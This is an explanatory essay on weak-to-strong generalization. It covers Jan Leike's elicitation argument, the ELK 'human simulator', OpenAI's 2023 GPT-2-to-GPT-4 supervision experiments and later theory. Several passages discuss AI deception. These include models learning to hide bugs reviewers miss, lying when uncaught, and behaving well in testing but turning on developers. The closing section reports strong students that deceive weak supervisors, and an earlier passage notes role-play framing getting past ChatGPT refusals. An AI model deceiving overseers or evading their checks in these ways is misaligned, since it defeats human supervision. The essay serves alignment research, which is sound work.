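# Weak-to-strong generalization as a test of whether models' grasp of human intent extends to superhuman AI

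## Why Leike expected understanding of intent to help align stronger models, 2022 to 2023

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model is trained on a less capable model's answers and becomes more accurate than that model. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023. They wanted to know whether people will be able to supervise AI systems that are better than people at the task. No such general system existed yet, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the future system. The large model outperformed its supervisor, though it usually fell well short of what it could do when trained on correct answers.

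The experiment grew out of an argument that Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, had been making since 2022. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Leike observed that language models already seem to understand a good deal of what people want. If so, a supervisor may only have to get a model to act on what it has already learned, rather than teach it human intent. Researchers call this elicitation, and a flawed supervisor might manage it.

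### Learning from human ratings

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The pretrained model can continue almost any text fluently but does not readily follow instructions. In finetuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want.

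The standard finetuning method then was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several of the model's answers to a request and pick the one they prefer. Since people can't rate every answer, developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The original model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

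RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the paper that reported OpenAI's experiment, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reader cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly. The reader can still give a rating, but it is no longer a reliable measure of whether the answer is good.

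In a July 2023 interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike explained that a reviewer who penalizes every bug they notice gives the model evidence for two rules: "Don't write bugs" and "Don't write bugs that humans find." The rules give different answers only when the reviewer is wrong. Factual questions have the same problem, because raters reward false statements they believe and fail to reward true ones they can't recognize. Leike's example was biology, where the model had learned many facts that he didn't know. He thought it "kind of crazy" that RLHF worked as well as it did.

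### Leike's reasons for optimism

One of Leike's reasons was that RLHF had worked. When he helped develop it with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, he thought they would probably fail to get it working well in the time they had. OpenAI later used it to train language models called InstructGPT, and users preferred one the size of GPT-2 to the original GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger. Leike did not think RLHF would align superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. But failure on the first serious attempt would have made him more pessimistic, so he argued that success should make him more optimistic.

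Leike's argument relied more on what the models seemed to know about people. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), he compared language models with the kind of AI that had looked likely a few years earlier, which would learn by playing games and maximize a simple score. Developers would have had to write a human-friendly objective for such an agent from scratch, and then probably teach it how human society works. Language models, he wrote, come "preloaded with a lot of humanity's knowledge", including "detailed knowledge about human preferences ...".

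In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from July, Filan (2023) objected that he had no compact specification of how a superintelligent AI should behave, so no model could extract one from his writing. Leike answered that the model would not need one. He said a model that had read everything Filan had written would be quite good at predicting his reactions to new situations, and that this would be enough for it to tell whether people would like some future state of the world. He was therefore not worried about teaching the system what people want, and said "the challenge is really to then get it to actually do it." He gave the example of a very competent sociopath who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it.

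This is a large concession. When Wiblin raised the same doubt, Leike called the models' understanding "an important first step" and said the main question then becomes how to get them to care.

Leike also argued that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, a buyer can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one, and reviewing a scientific paper takes far less work than producing it. People could then judge AI work that they could not have done themselves, particularly with AI help. In an experiment at OpenAI, people who saw critiques written by a GPT-3.5 model found 50% more flaws in summaries than people without them. Methods like this, which improve the supervision itself, are called scalable oversight.

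Leike also set a lower target than superintelligence. In another 2022 post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he argued for building a system that helps researchers find better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve the whole problem once and for all. This idea became the core of the Superalignment plan that OpenAI announced in July 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would lead a new team with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then and four years to solve the core technical problems. The team would try to make a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher trustworthy, then run it at scale to work out how to align its successor, and so on. Leike told Wiblin that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people and that perhaps nobody alive could find out. He called aligning the next model in the series a "substantially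 easier problem".

Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. Christiano accepted many of the high-level points in Leike's post, but said that Leike had counted as good news some results that Christiano would have strongly expected anyway, and had not listed the corresponding bad news. Mowshowitz (2023) reproduced the exchange in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*.

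### Generalization, before the experiment

Leike originally hoped not to depend on generalization. People cannot check everything an AI system does, but they can check a random sample. If the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones, a model that behaves well on the sample should behave well on the rest. Leike wanted to avoid cases unlike the training data because neural networks are less predictable on them.

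By July 2023, Leike had partly changed his mind. He told Filan that a new group led by Collin Burns was studying whether researchers could understand this kind of generalization well enough to use it. One method was to call questions "easy" if a small model answered them correctly, train a large model on only those questions, and test it on the hard ones. Another, which Leike described to Wiblin, was to train a large model on a small model's labels, errors included, and measure how much of its full accuracy it still reached. He hoped such methods would eventually draw out a model's own best judgment of what is true, whereas RLHF draws out what the rater believes. He told Filan that "we haven't actually proven this out."

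Leike's evidence at that point was mixed. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on instructions almost entirely in English, and it followed instructions in other languages too, though it sometimes answered a German request in English. Refusals carried over much less well. ChatGPT would decline to help with a crime and then help once the user framed the request as role play. Leike could not explain why following instructions carried over better than refusing, and he doubted anyone could.

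### Three claims in one argument

Leike's hope combines three claims, and each of the first two can be true while the next is false:

- (a) The model represents what people intend.
- (b) Training on imperfect labels can make the model act on that representation.
- (c) This still works when the model is more capable than every human who might supervise it.

Most of the evidence Leike cited about the models' understanding supports (a). GPT-4 could argue a moral question from several philosophical standpoints, which he took as a sign that it understood what people mean by morality. But the sociopath in Leike's comparison also fully satisfies (a), and knowing that a model can describe what people want does not tell us what it will do after finetuning.

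The case for (b) also assumes that training finds existing knowledge more readily than it builds something new. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only need to draw out that knowledge. Leike gave Filan a similar argument using a deliberately unrealistic example, in which a single neuron registers whether a piece of code is bad. Each correct label can rule out about half of the remaining candidate neurons, so the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. For GPT-2, with roughly 300,000 neurons, that comes to 18 or 19 labels.

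The calculation assumes correct labels. If the labels come from a person who misses some bugs, and another neuron registers whether a person would notice a bug, the same search will pick that neuron because it fits the labels better. A model that understands people very well is quite likely to contain something like this. Evidence for (a) is therefore evidence that the model has what it needs to identify either the actual bugs or only those a person would notice.

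Claim (c) is harder to test than (b). An experimenter needs correct answers to measure whether a model has surpassed its supervisor, and there may be none for tasks beyond every human supervisor. Success with today's models would be a reason to take (c) seriously, but it would not show whether the same training works on knowledge that no person has.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu had worked out the case against (b) in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a year before Leike's post on optimism. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model within the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they like. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine.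 To predict that footage correctly, the model must in some sense have registered the tampering, and the problem is to get the model to report it.

The obvious approach is to add a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated cases. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this as plausible at first sight, since the model already has the information and the most natural way to answer may be to translate it into human terms. It calls a component that does so a direct translator. But training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers in the simple cases. If the diamond is gone but the footage shows it in place, the direct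 translator says that it is gone, while the human simulator says that it is safe.

Errors in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 5% of the training cases, a perfect direct translator disagrees with the labels 5% of the time, while a perfect human simulator matches them every time by reproducing the mistakes. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the simulator. If the labels contain no errors, the two score the same, and which one the network learns depends on something else, such as which is simpler to learn.

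The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal from the organization where Christiano worked to favor direct translators over human simulators by rewarding components whose answers are harder to predict. The reasoning is that a direct translator draws on more information than a simulator does. But a human simulator can pass this test by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the conclusions a person might reach.

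None of this shows that training usually produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work in the worst case, so one plausible story of failure was enough to reject a method. How often the failure happens in real networks is an empirical question, and in 2023 people's guesses differed widely. Wiblin asked Leike a version of this question: if trainers catch a model lying nine times out of ten and mistakenly reward it the tenth time, does it learn not to lie, or to lie when it can get away with it? Leike replied that nobody knew and that the way to find out was to run experiments.

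Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubted that the Superalignment plan as a whole would survive such problems. He argued that if each model aligns the next, flaws pass down the line in "at best a large game of telephone", and every step still faces the unsolved problem of how a less capable system can align a more capable one. He also thought that evaluation tends to be easy exactly when nobody needs to worry about deception. In the same piece, he suggested that any plan of this type begin by finding out whether a weaker AI can align a stronger one. Burns's group was already working on a small version of that problem.

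## The December 2023 experiment and what it found

OpenAI released the experiment on 14 December 2023. For each task, Burns and colleagues took three steps:

1. They finetuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. This was the weak supervisor. It then labelled a second batch of examples, getting some of them wrong.
2. They finetuned a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. This was the strong student.
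3. They finetuned a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, served as an estimate of the best the large model could do.

One task used school-level science questions, each paired with a proposed answer that was either right or wrong. The researchers split the questions in half, trained the supervisor on the first half and had it label the second. On tasks like this the labels were probabilities, so a label of 0.3 meant the supervisor gave the proposed answer a 30% chance of being right. The student trained only on those probabilities, and the researchers then tested all three models on a separate set of questions with known answers.

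The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family. They shared a general architecture and pretraining dataset, but their pretraining compute varied by a factor of ten million. The family doesn't include the models OpenAI released as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which is why the researchers call the supervisor "GPT-2-level". None of the models had gone through RLHF. While developing their methods, the researchers set aside GPT-4 itself and about half of the language datasets to avoid tuning the methods to the test.

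The result was hard to predict. The training in step 2 pushes the student to match its supervisor's labels, and with unlimited data and perfect optimization it would match them exactly, mistakes included. The elicitation argument was a reason to expect better, because the labels only have to indicate that the task is to pick out correct answers, and labels with many errors might still do that. In the researchers' words, the student should "learn the intent of the supervisor, but not to imitate its mistakes." When Burns previewed the work at a talk that week and asked what people expected, someone guessed that the large model would get worse. Burns said his own intuitions conflicted.

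### Measuring the gain

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues define as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong ceiling 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that reached 90% would have a PGR of 1.

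PGR makes tasks of different difficulty comparable, but it doesn't show the size of the gap. A student that moves from 60% to 61% when the ceiling is 62% also has a PGR of 0.5. PGR also omits how well the large model would have done with no finetuning at all, which mattered for chess.

### Results in three settings

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions, with roughly as many yes answers as no answers, so guessing would score 50%. A GPT-2-level model trained on correct labels scored about 62%, and GPT-4 about 90%, according to a February 2024 talk by Burns and Izmailov.

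Naive finetuning worked well here. PGR stayed above 20% even when the student had used many orders of magnitude more computing power than its supervisor, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, it was typically about 50%. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor, as expected, but also with the size of the student. The second trend is more encouraging for anyone hoping to supervise models far more capable than themselves.

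The results on chess puzzles were more mixed. The models received the moves played so far and had to write the best next move, which is unique in these puzzles. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For any one supervisor, PGR fell as student size increased. Larger models could solve many more puzzles after training on correct labels, but training on a weak supervisor's moves brought out little of that extra ability.

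The third setting was reward modelling for ChatGPT. Each example was a conversation with two possible replies and a human rater's choice between them. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Accuracies ranged from roughly 60% to 72%, so recovering a tenth of even the widest gap would add only about one percentage point.

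This setting is the closest to what people want from an assistant, and its results were the worst. Burns told his audience that it was "arguably what we care about even more" than the language tasks. It is also the most direct test of Leike's hope, and if language models already know a great deal about what people prefer, naive finetuning on weak labels drew out very little of that knowledge. The researchers could not explain the difference. They suggested that pretrained models may naturally represent something like whether a statement is correct, but not how two replies compare.

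Two features of the reward-modelling test limit what even a high score could have shown. The "correct" labels were the raters' own choices, so the ceiling measures agreement with people who are sometimes wrong. The researchers also measured the reward model's accuracy but did not use the model to train an assistant.

### Copied mistakes

The students picked up some of their supervisors' errors. On a task with one right answer per question, a perfect student agrees with its supervisor exactly when the supervisor is right, so their rate of agreement equals the supervisor's accuracy. In all three settings, the rate of agreement for naively finetuned students was often noticeably higher than their supervisors' accuracy.

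The student copied its supervisor more as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had gone through the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the final PGR, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did. This surprised the researchers, because larger models are usually better at fitting whatever they train on.

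### Rewarding the student's own confidence

The most successful improvement on the language tasks was a change to the training target that makes it easier for the student to disagree with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues call it an auxiliary confidence loss. In place of the weak label, the student trains toward a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own thresholded prediction

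The thresholded prediction is the student's current answer rounded to 1 or 0. The researchers set the cutoff so that half the examples in each batch become 1, since about half the proposed answers are correct. The number α sets how much weight the student's own answer receives.

Suppose the weak label is 0.3, meaning the supervisor leans toward "wrong", but the student's prediction is above the cutoff and so counts as 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This trains the student to treat the answer as probably right, whereas naive finetuning would have pulled it toward 0.3.

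At this setting, the supervisor's label can no longer override the student's answer on any single example. If the student's answer rounds to 1, the target is at least 0.75, and if it rounds to 0, the target is at most 0.25. The weak labels must therefore have most of their effect early in training. The researchers started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

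With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On many datasets the student came close to its full accuracy. It also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, as intended.

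The gains depended on a wide gap between supervisor and student. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning, and EleutherAI, an open-source research group, later found only weak evidence that it helps at modest model sizes. The loss hurt performance on two or three of the 22 datasets, mostly ones where larger models did not reliably do better even with correct labels. The balancing step also requires the trainer to know roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", and it is practical only when there are few possible answers. The method did not help with reward modelling.

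Using the method for alignment raises a further worry. It reinforces the student's answers whenever the student is confident, even if the student disagrees with its supervisor only because it has learned a different task from the one intended. At the February 2024 talk, an audience member asked how a loss that favours the strong model's own intuitions would transfer alignment from the weaker model. Burns replied that he did not think of the method as transferring alignment between models. He said the supervisors would most likely be people, trying to communicate the desired behaviour to a model more capable than they are. His reply clarifies the goal but doesn't explain how anyone would distinguish cases where the student is right from cases where it has learned the wrong task.

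### Intermediate models and extra practice

Bootstrapping replaces one large step with several small ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for an even larger one, and so on. The Superalignment plan relied on the same idea. Burns and colleagues tested it on chess, using two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student.

Bootstrapping helped in chess, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had levelled off under naive finetuning. This is some evidence against Mowshowitz's comparison with a game of telephone, at least for chess, since passing the labels through more models lost less than passing them directly from the weakest to the strongest. But the gains on language tasks were small, and there were none on reward modelling. According to the researchers, bootstrapping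 helps when PGR is high for small gaps and low for large ones. That was true of chess, but in the other two settings PGR held steady or improved as the gap grew.

For reward modelling, the researchers had success with a different method, which they call generative finetuning. Before training the student on any preference labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations. They included both good and bad replies but left out the ratings, so this step gave no direct information about which replies people preferred. They hoped it would make the features of such conversations more prominent in the model, and so easier to draw out by training on weak labels.

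This extra step added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR. It also improved models trained on correct labels, and the researchers measured the gain against that higher ceiling, so the improvement does not come only from the student being better prepared. Also stopping training at the best point, which again requires the correct answers, brought PGR to 30% to 40%. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have carried information about good answers that a weak supervisor could not have supplied.

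Most of the other methods the researchers tried helped little. These included limiting how much finetuning could change the model, adding random noise to the labels, and training the student to give consistent answers to reworded questions. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. The researchers had not tuned these methods carefully, and said some might work with more effort.

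### Comparisons with little or no finetuning

A student can outperform its supervisor even if the supervision contributed little. An audience member at Burns's preview talk made this point by asking whether the large model would do better if it ignored the weak labels.

The researchers compared finetuning with few-shot prompting on seven of the language datasets. In few-shot prompting, the model sees five labelled examples in its prompt and its parameters don't change. Prompting did poorly for most models, but for the largest it rivalled finetuning on many tasks when both used correct labels. When both used weak labels, prompting the largest students matched or beat naive finetuning, though finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than either.

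So the largest models could do many of these tasks after very little instruction. This fits the elicitation argument, because the models evidently already had the knowledge. It also makes the headline result less impressive, since recovering GPT-4's ability is easier when five examples will bring out much of it. Burns expected prompting to break down as models advance. The paper suggests caution because pretraining text may have included material much like these tasks, which would help prompting in particular.

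The chess results are a clearer warning, because some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse on the puzzles than the same models had done before finetuning. Burns and colleagues found this by also testing the large models without finetuning. These models could already solve some puzzles because their pretraining data included many games by fairly strong players. PGR compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling, so it can be positive even when the student has lost some of the skill it started with.

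In a related test, researchers finetuned chess models on correct labels for easy puzzles only. The models improved on average across all puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as models with no finetuning, or slightly worse. Errors in the labels cannot explain that result. It suggests that accurate labels may not be enough when a supervisor can judge only the easier cases.

The researchers also found evidence that finetuning on weak labels makes the right answers easier to read from a model's internal activations, even where the model's outputs don't reflect them. They tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations without altering the model. On a group of language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original large model. After the model was finetuned on weak labels, a new probe trained on correct labels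 reached 78%, compared with 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. This supports the idea that weak supervision can draw out knowledge, though recovering what the model's outputs left out still required a probe trained on correct labels.

### The researchers' own reading

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about the method's place in OpenAI's plans, Leike wrote that the team had not yet studied how well a reward model trained this way would hold up under optimization. This matters because an assistant trained against a reward model may learn to produce answers that exploit the reward model's errors. He also wrote that using the method on tasks nobody can check requires a "leap of faith on generalization", and that he was personally not a fan of this. He thought the method could still be useful for checking models trained in other ways.

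He also estimated how much it might contribute, calling the numbers an educated guess. The team was aiming at models up to about four orders of magnitude beyond human level, measured in effective pretraining compute. Naive weak-to-strong training might cover only one of those orders of magnitude, with the rest coming from the relative ease of evaluation and from scalable oversight.

Burns and colleagues called their results "highly encouraging". Students had outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination the researchers tried, and simple methods had sometimes improved the result a great deal. They listed several ways the comparison with superhuman models might be too favourable, and presented their methods as proofs of concept that nobody should deploy yet. They also took the remaining gap as a warning that if people keep training reward models directly on human judgments, a superhuman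 one may fall well short of what it could do. In the December paper, they concluded that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". They changed "will likely" to "may" in the version published at a machine learning conference in July 2024.

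## Whether the comparison holds for superhuman models

A small model supervising a large one resembles a person supervising a superhuman model in that both supervisors know less than their students. Burns and colleagues warned that the two cases might differ in other ways. A superhuman model may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. Its knowledge may also be harder to draw out, because no person wrote it down. Either difference would make their results too optimistic. Leike, one of the paper's authors, worried about tasks that nobody can check, and people outside OpenAI questioned the larger plan.

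### Copying human errors

In the 2023 experiment, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. That may not hold when the supervisor is a person. A superhuman model pretrained on human text, including human misconceptions, will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. GPT-4's pretraining did not specifically teach it to imitate smaller models. A superhuman student may therefore learn to imitate its human supervisor more easily than GPT-4 learned to imitate its weaker one. Burns and colleagues included this caveat in OpenAI's public announcement.

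The researchers also varied how easily the student could copy the supervisor's errors, to test how much this matters. In one test, they trained simple linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal activations for the school science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features in those activations. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it barely improved on its supervisor.

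The researchers then took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn. Finally, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the added errors, in effect removing the random errors and keeping the supervisor's own.

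Human mistakes are more like the weak supervisor's errors than random ones. A reviewer who doesn't understand a certain kind of bug will probably miss it in every program. So the accuracy of human labels isn't enough to predict how well a student will generalize from them.

In the most extreme test, the researchers made the supervisor's answers trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that gave the answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell to 0.002 with naive finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its results varied so much that the average is hard to distinguish from zero.

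This test probably overstates the problem, because a superhuman model would have to predict its supervisor's answer instead of reading it in the question. It does show that the most successful method of 2023 depended on the supervisor's answers being hard to copy. Burns and colleagues suggested a more realistic test, having third graders label the training data for a strong model. The errors would then be human, and adults would still know the right answers.

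### Why disagreement can guarantee a gain

Later theoretical work explains why copying matters so much. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

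The supervisor's and student's errors are the average squared differences between their answers and the correct ones. The disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement after training is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof makes four assumptions:

- The task is to predict a number, and training minimizes the average squared error.
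- The student's internal features stay fixed, and training only chooses a function of those features from a convex set. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear functions meet this condition, so it holds when developers train only the last layer of a network.
- Some function in the set gives the correct answers.
- Training finds the function in the set that best fits the supervisor's labels over all possible data.

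In the geometric argument, each possible way of answering is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The student can reach any point in a convex region that contains the correct answers but may not contain the supervisor's. Training moves the student to the point in that region closest to the supervisor.

The line from the student to the supervisor and the line from the student to the correct answers meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step toward the correct answers would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, but the student is already at the closest point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct answers is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which gives the inequality.

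A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has zero disagreement with it, so it has the same error and gains nothing. This happens whenever the supervisor's answers lie within the student's region. The science-question test had much the same setup, because the student had every feature its supervisor used.

The theorem therefore gives only limited reassurance about superhuman models. The student outperforms its supervisor because it cannot reproduce some of the supervisor's errors. If a superhuman model's features include everything needed to predict a person's mistakes, the gain the theorem guarantees may be zero, no matter how much else the model knows.

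Charikar and colleagues relaxed the last two assumptions, allowing a function that is only nearly correct and a limited number of labels. This adds error terms that shrink as the function gets closer to the truth and the number of labels grows. In their experiments, the gain closely matched the disagreement.

OpenAI's language tasks required yes-or-no answers, though, which a theorem about squared error does not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification, but only for an unusual kind of training. They measure disagreement with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and usually gives a different value when the two are swapped. Their proof needs the student's probabilities first, whereas standard training puts the supervisor's first. It also needs the student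 to average the outputs of many final layers, although 100 were enough in their experiments. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a paper on how such gains arise in neural networks, makes the broader criticism that theories of this kind typically don't guarantee a gain under practical training.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that in classification, the student's improvement cannot exceed a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the supervisor. Training on weak labels reduces that disagreement, so the training objective itself lowers this limit.

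Theorists usually explain why students do better than merely copying their supervisors by assuming that the students have some advantage over them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger or different limits on how closely training fits the labels, and stopping training early. Developers could still choose the limits and the stopping point for a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that such limits helped little, but they noted that their students were already bad at copying and that limits could matter more for students that copy well.

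### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

GPT-4's pretraining data included a great deal of text by people who could answer simple science questions, and very likely included questions similar to the ones in the experiment. The weak labels may only have had to elicit a kind of answer the model had already learned from that text. A superhuman model may have learned some of its most important knowledge other than from human text, for instance through reinforcement learning, and that knowledge could be harder to elicit. One reader of the paper suspected that exposure in pretraining explained much of the result, since a few examples in a prompt were enough to get good answers from the largest models.

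Hagendorff, a researcher outside OpenAI, expected superhuman models to have abilities that researchers don't know about, and asked how alignment could work in those cases. He still applauded OpenAI for moving from speculation to experiment, according to AIPressRoom's *Now we know what OpenAI's superalignment team has been up to*.

Burns and colleagues tried to remove the problem with a test on images. Their students were models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, so the students had never seen an example of the classification task. The supervisor, an older image classifier called AlexNet, labelled 40,000 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the student's fixed features to match those labels.

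On 10,000 other photographs, AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the stronger of two students was right 64.2% of the time. The same student reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so its PGR was 41.5%. The other student scored 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when trained on correct labels, so its PGR was 57.8%.

This is good evidence that a student can outperform its supervisor on a task it has never seen labelled. It is weaker evidence about superhuman knowledge, because people chose ImageNet's categories and can usually recognize them.

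In May 2026, Yao, Wang and colleagues looked at pretraining more directly in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took saved copies of two open language models from different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each copy to judge which of two replies is more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a model with about a billion parameters. The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Later copies did increasingly well, until the improvement levelled off and accuracy began to fluctuate.

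The study also tested how easily a linear classifier could detect the relevant distinction in each copy's activations. This measure predicted success with weak labels better than the copy's skill at predicting text did. On Pythia's harmlessness data, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in that success.

These results support the elicitation argument, because the weak labels helped little until the model had learned something they could elicit. They also make the worry about superhuman knowledge more specific. A student seems to need a representation of the task that a simple classifier can read, and nobody knows whether superhuman models will have such representations of ideas that no person has. The study cannot settle this, because Pythia and OLMo were trained on plenty of human writing about what is helpful or harmful.

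Yao and colleagues say pretraining is essential for weak-to-strong generalization. They base this partly on a mathematical model in which a student starting from random values fails to learn even from correct labels, but they acknowledge that other theorists have found gains without pretraining in some settings. Their tests on language models did not cover mathematics or programming.

### Tasks without an answer key

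Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, and acknowledged that no such labels will exist for superhuman tasks that people cannot evaluate. Without them, developers would struggle even to choose a method, since the confidence loss helped greatly on the language tasks but not at all on reward modelling.

Under Charikar's theorem, a student must be capable of giving the correct answers for its disagreement with its supervisor to guarantee a gain in accuracy. Anyone can measure the disagreement without knowing who is right, but developers would need some independent reason to believe the student meets this condition, because a student that has learned the wrong task also disagrees with its supervisor.

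Burns and colleagues also suggested looking for behaviour that is consistent across related questions and can be drawn out without changing the model very much. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike proposed combining many consistency checks, which would compare a model's claims with its answers to differently worded questions, its own explanations, and the claims of a copy trained on human labels. Each added check makes lying harder to sustain, so a model that passed them all would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". He hoped that developers could add enough checks that the model would be unable to lie consistently. A human simulator might still pass some of them, because mistaken human beliefs can be consistent too.

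Leike disliked the "leap of faith" from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. He expected a superhuman model to understand when its developers were taking that leap, which would make the leap "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us." If so, good results on every task with known answers would not be enough, because the model could behave well throughout testing and differently afterwards.

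Leike therefore preferred to combine the method with scalable oversight. For example, people could compare answers with AI help, and developers could train their strongest model as a reward model on the better labels that result. Developers could also use oversight wherever people can judge the work and rely on generalization only for the rest. A more cautious option was to train the main model with scalable oversight, then use a separate reward model, trained with weak-to-strong methods, to look for problems. Mistakes by that reward model would matter less, because developers would not be training the main model to satisfy it.

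Leike also aimed for the method to work only up to roughly four orders of magnitude beyond human level, far short of superintelligence, which he placed more than ten beyond. Automated researchers would have to cover the rest. He expected one or two of the four to come from evaluation being easier than generation. Earlier work on InstructGPT had found that OpenAI's raters could judge answers two to three orders of magnitude beyond the level at which they could write them.

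The 2023 experiment covered about seven orders of magnitude, more than the target of four, but that range ended at GPT-4, and the students usually recovered only part of the gap. Leike also suggested that a target of four might be too low, because models and people have different strengths. GPT-4 would have beaten anyone at trivia but lost to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that is better than human researchers at every part of their work will probably be far better at some parts, and so may be more than four orders of magnitude ahead.

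### Deception and unsolved philosophy

Burns and colleagues also listed their assumptions about future models, which they said still needed testing. One is that a pretrained model will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so will not be deceptive before finetuning. Another is that a concept such as honesty will be natural enough to the model for weak labels to draw it out. The model's concept of honesty would also have to extend to situations people don't understand, in a way they would endorse if they did.

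The assumption about deception is hard to reconcile with their point about hidden knowledge. They expected that superhuman models might acquire some abilities through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to achieve results. If so, developers may not be able to start from a superhuman model that has no goals.

The 2023 experiment did not test for deception. But Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) later found in *Super(ficial)-alignment* that strong students trained toward conflicting goals can behave well in areas their weak supervisors know about and badly in areas the supervisors don't, especially when the students are much more capable than the supervisors.

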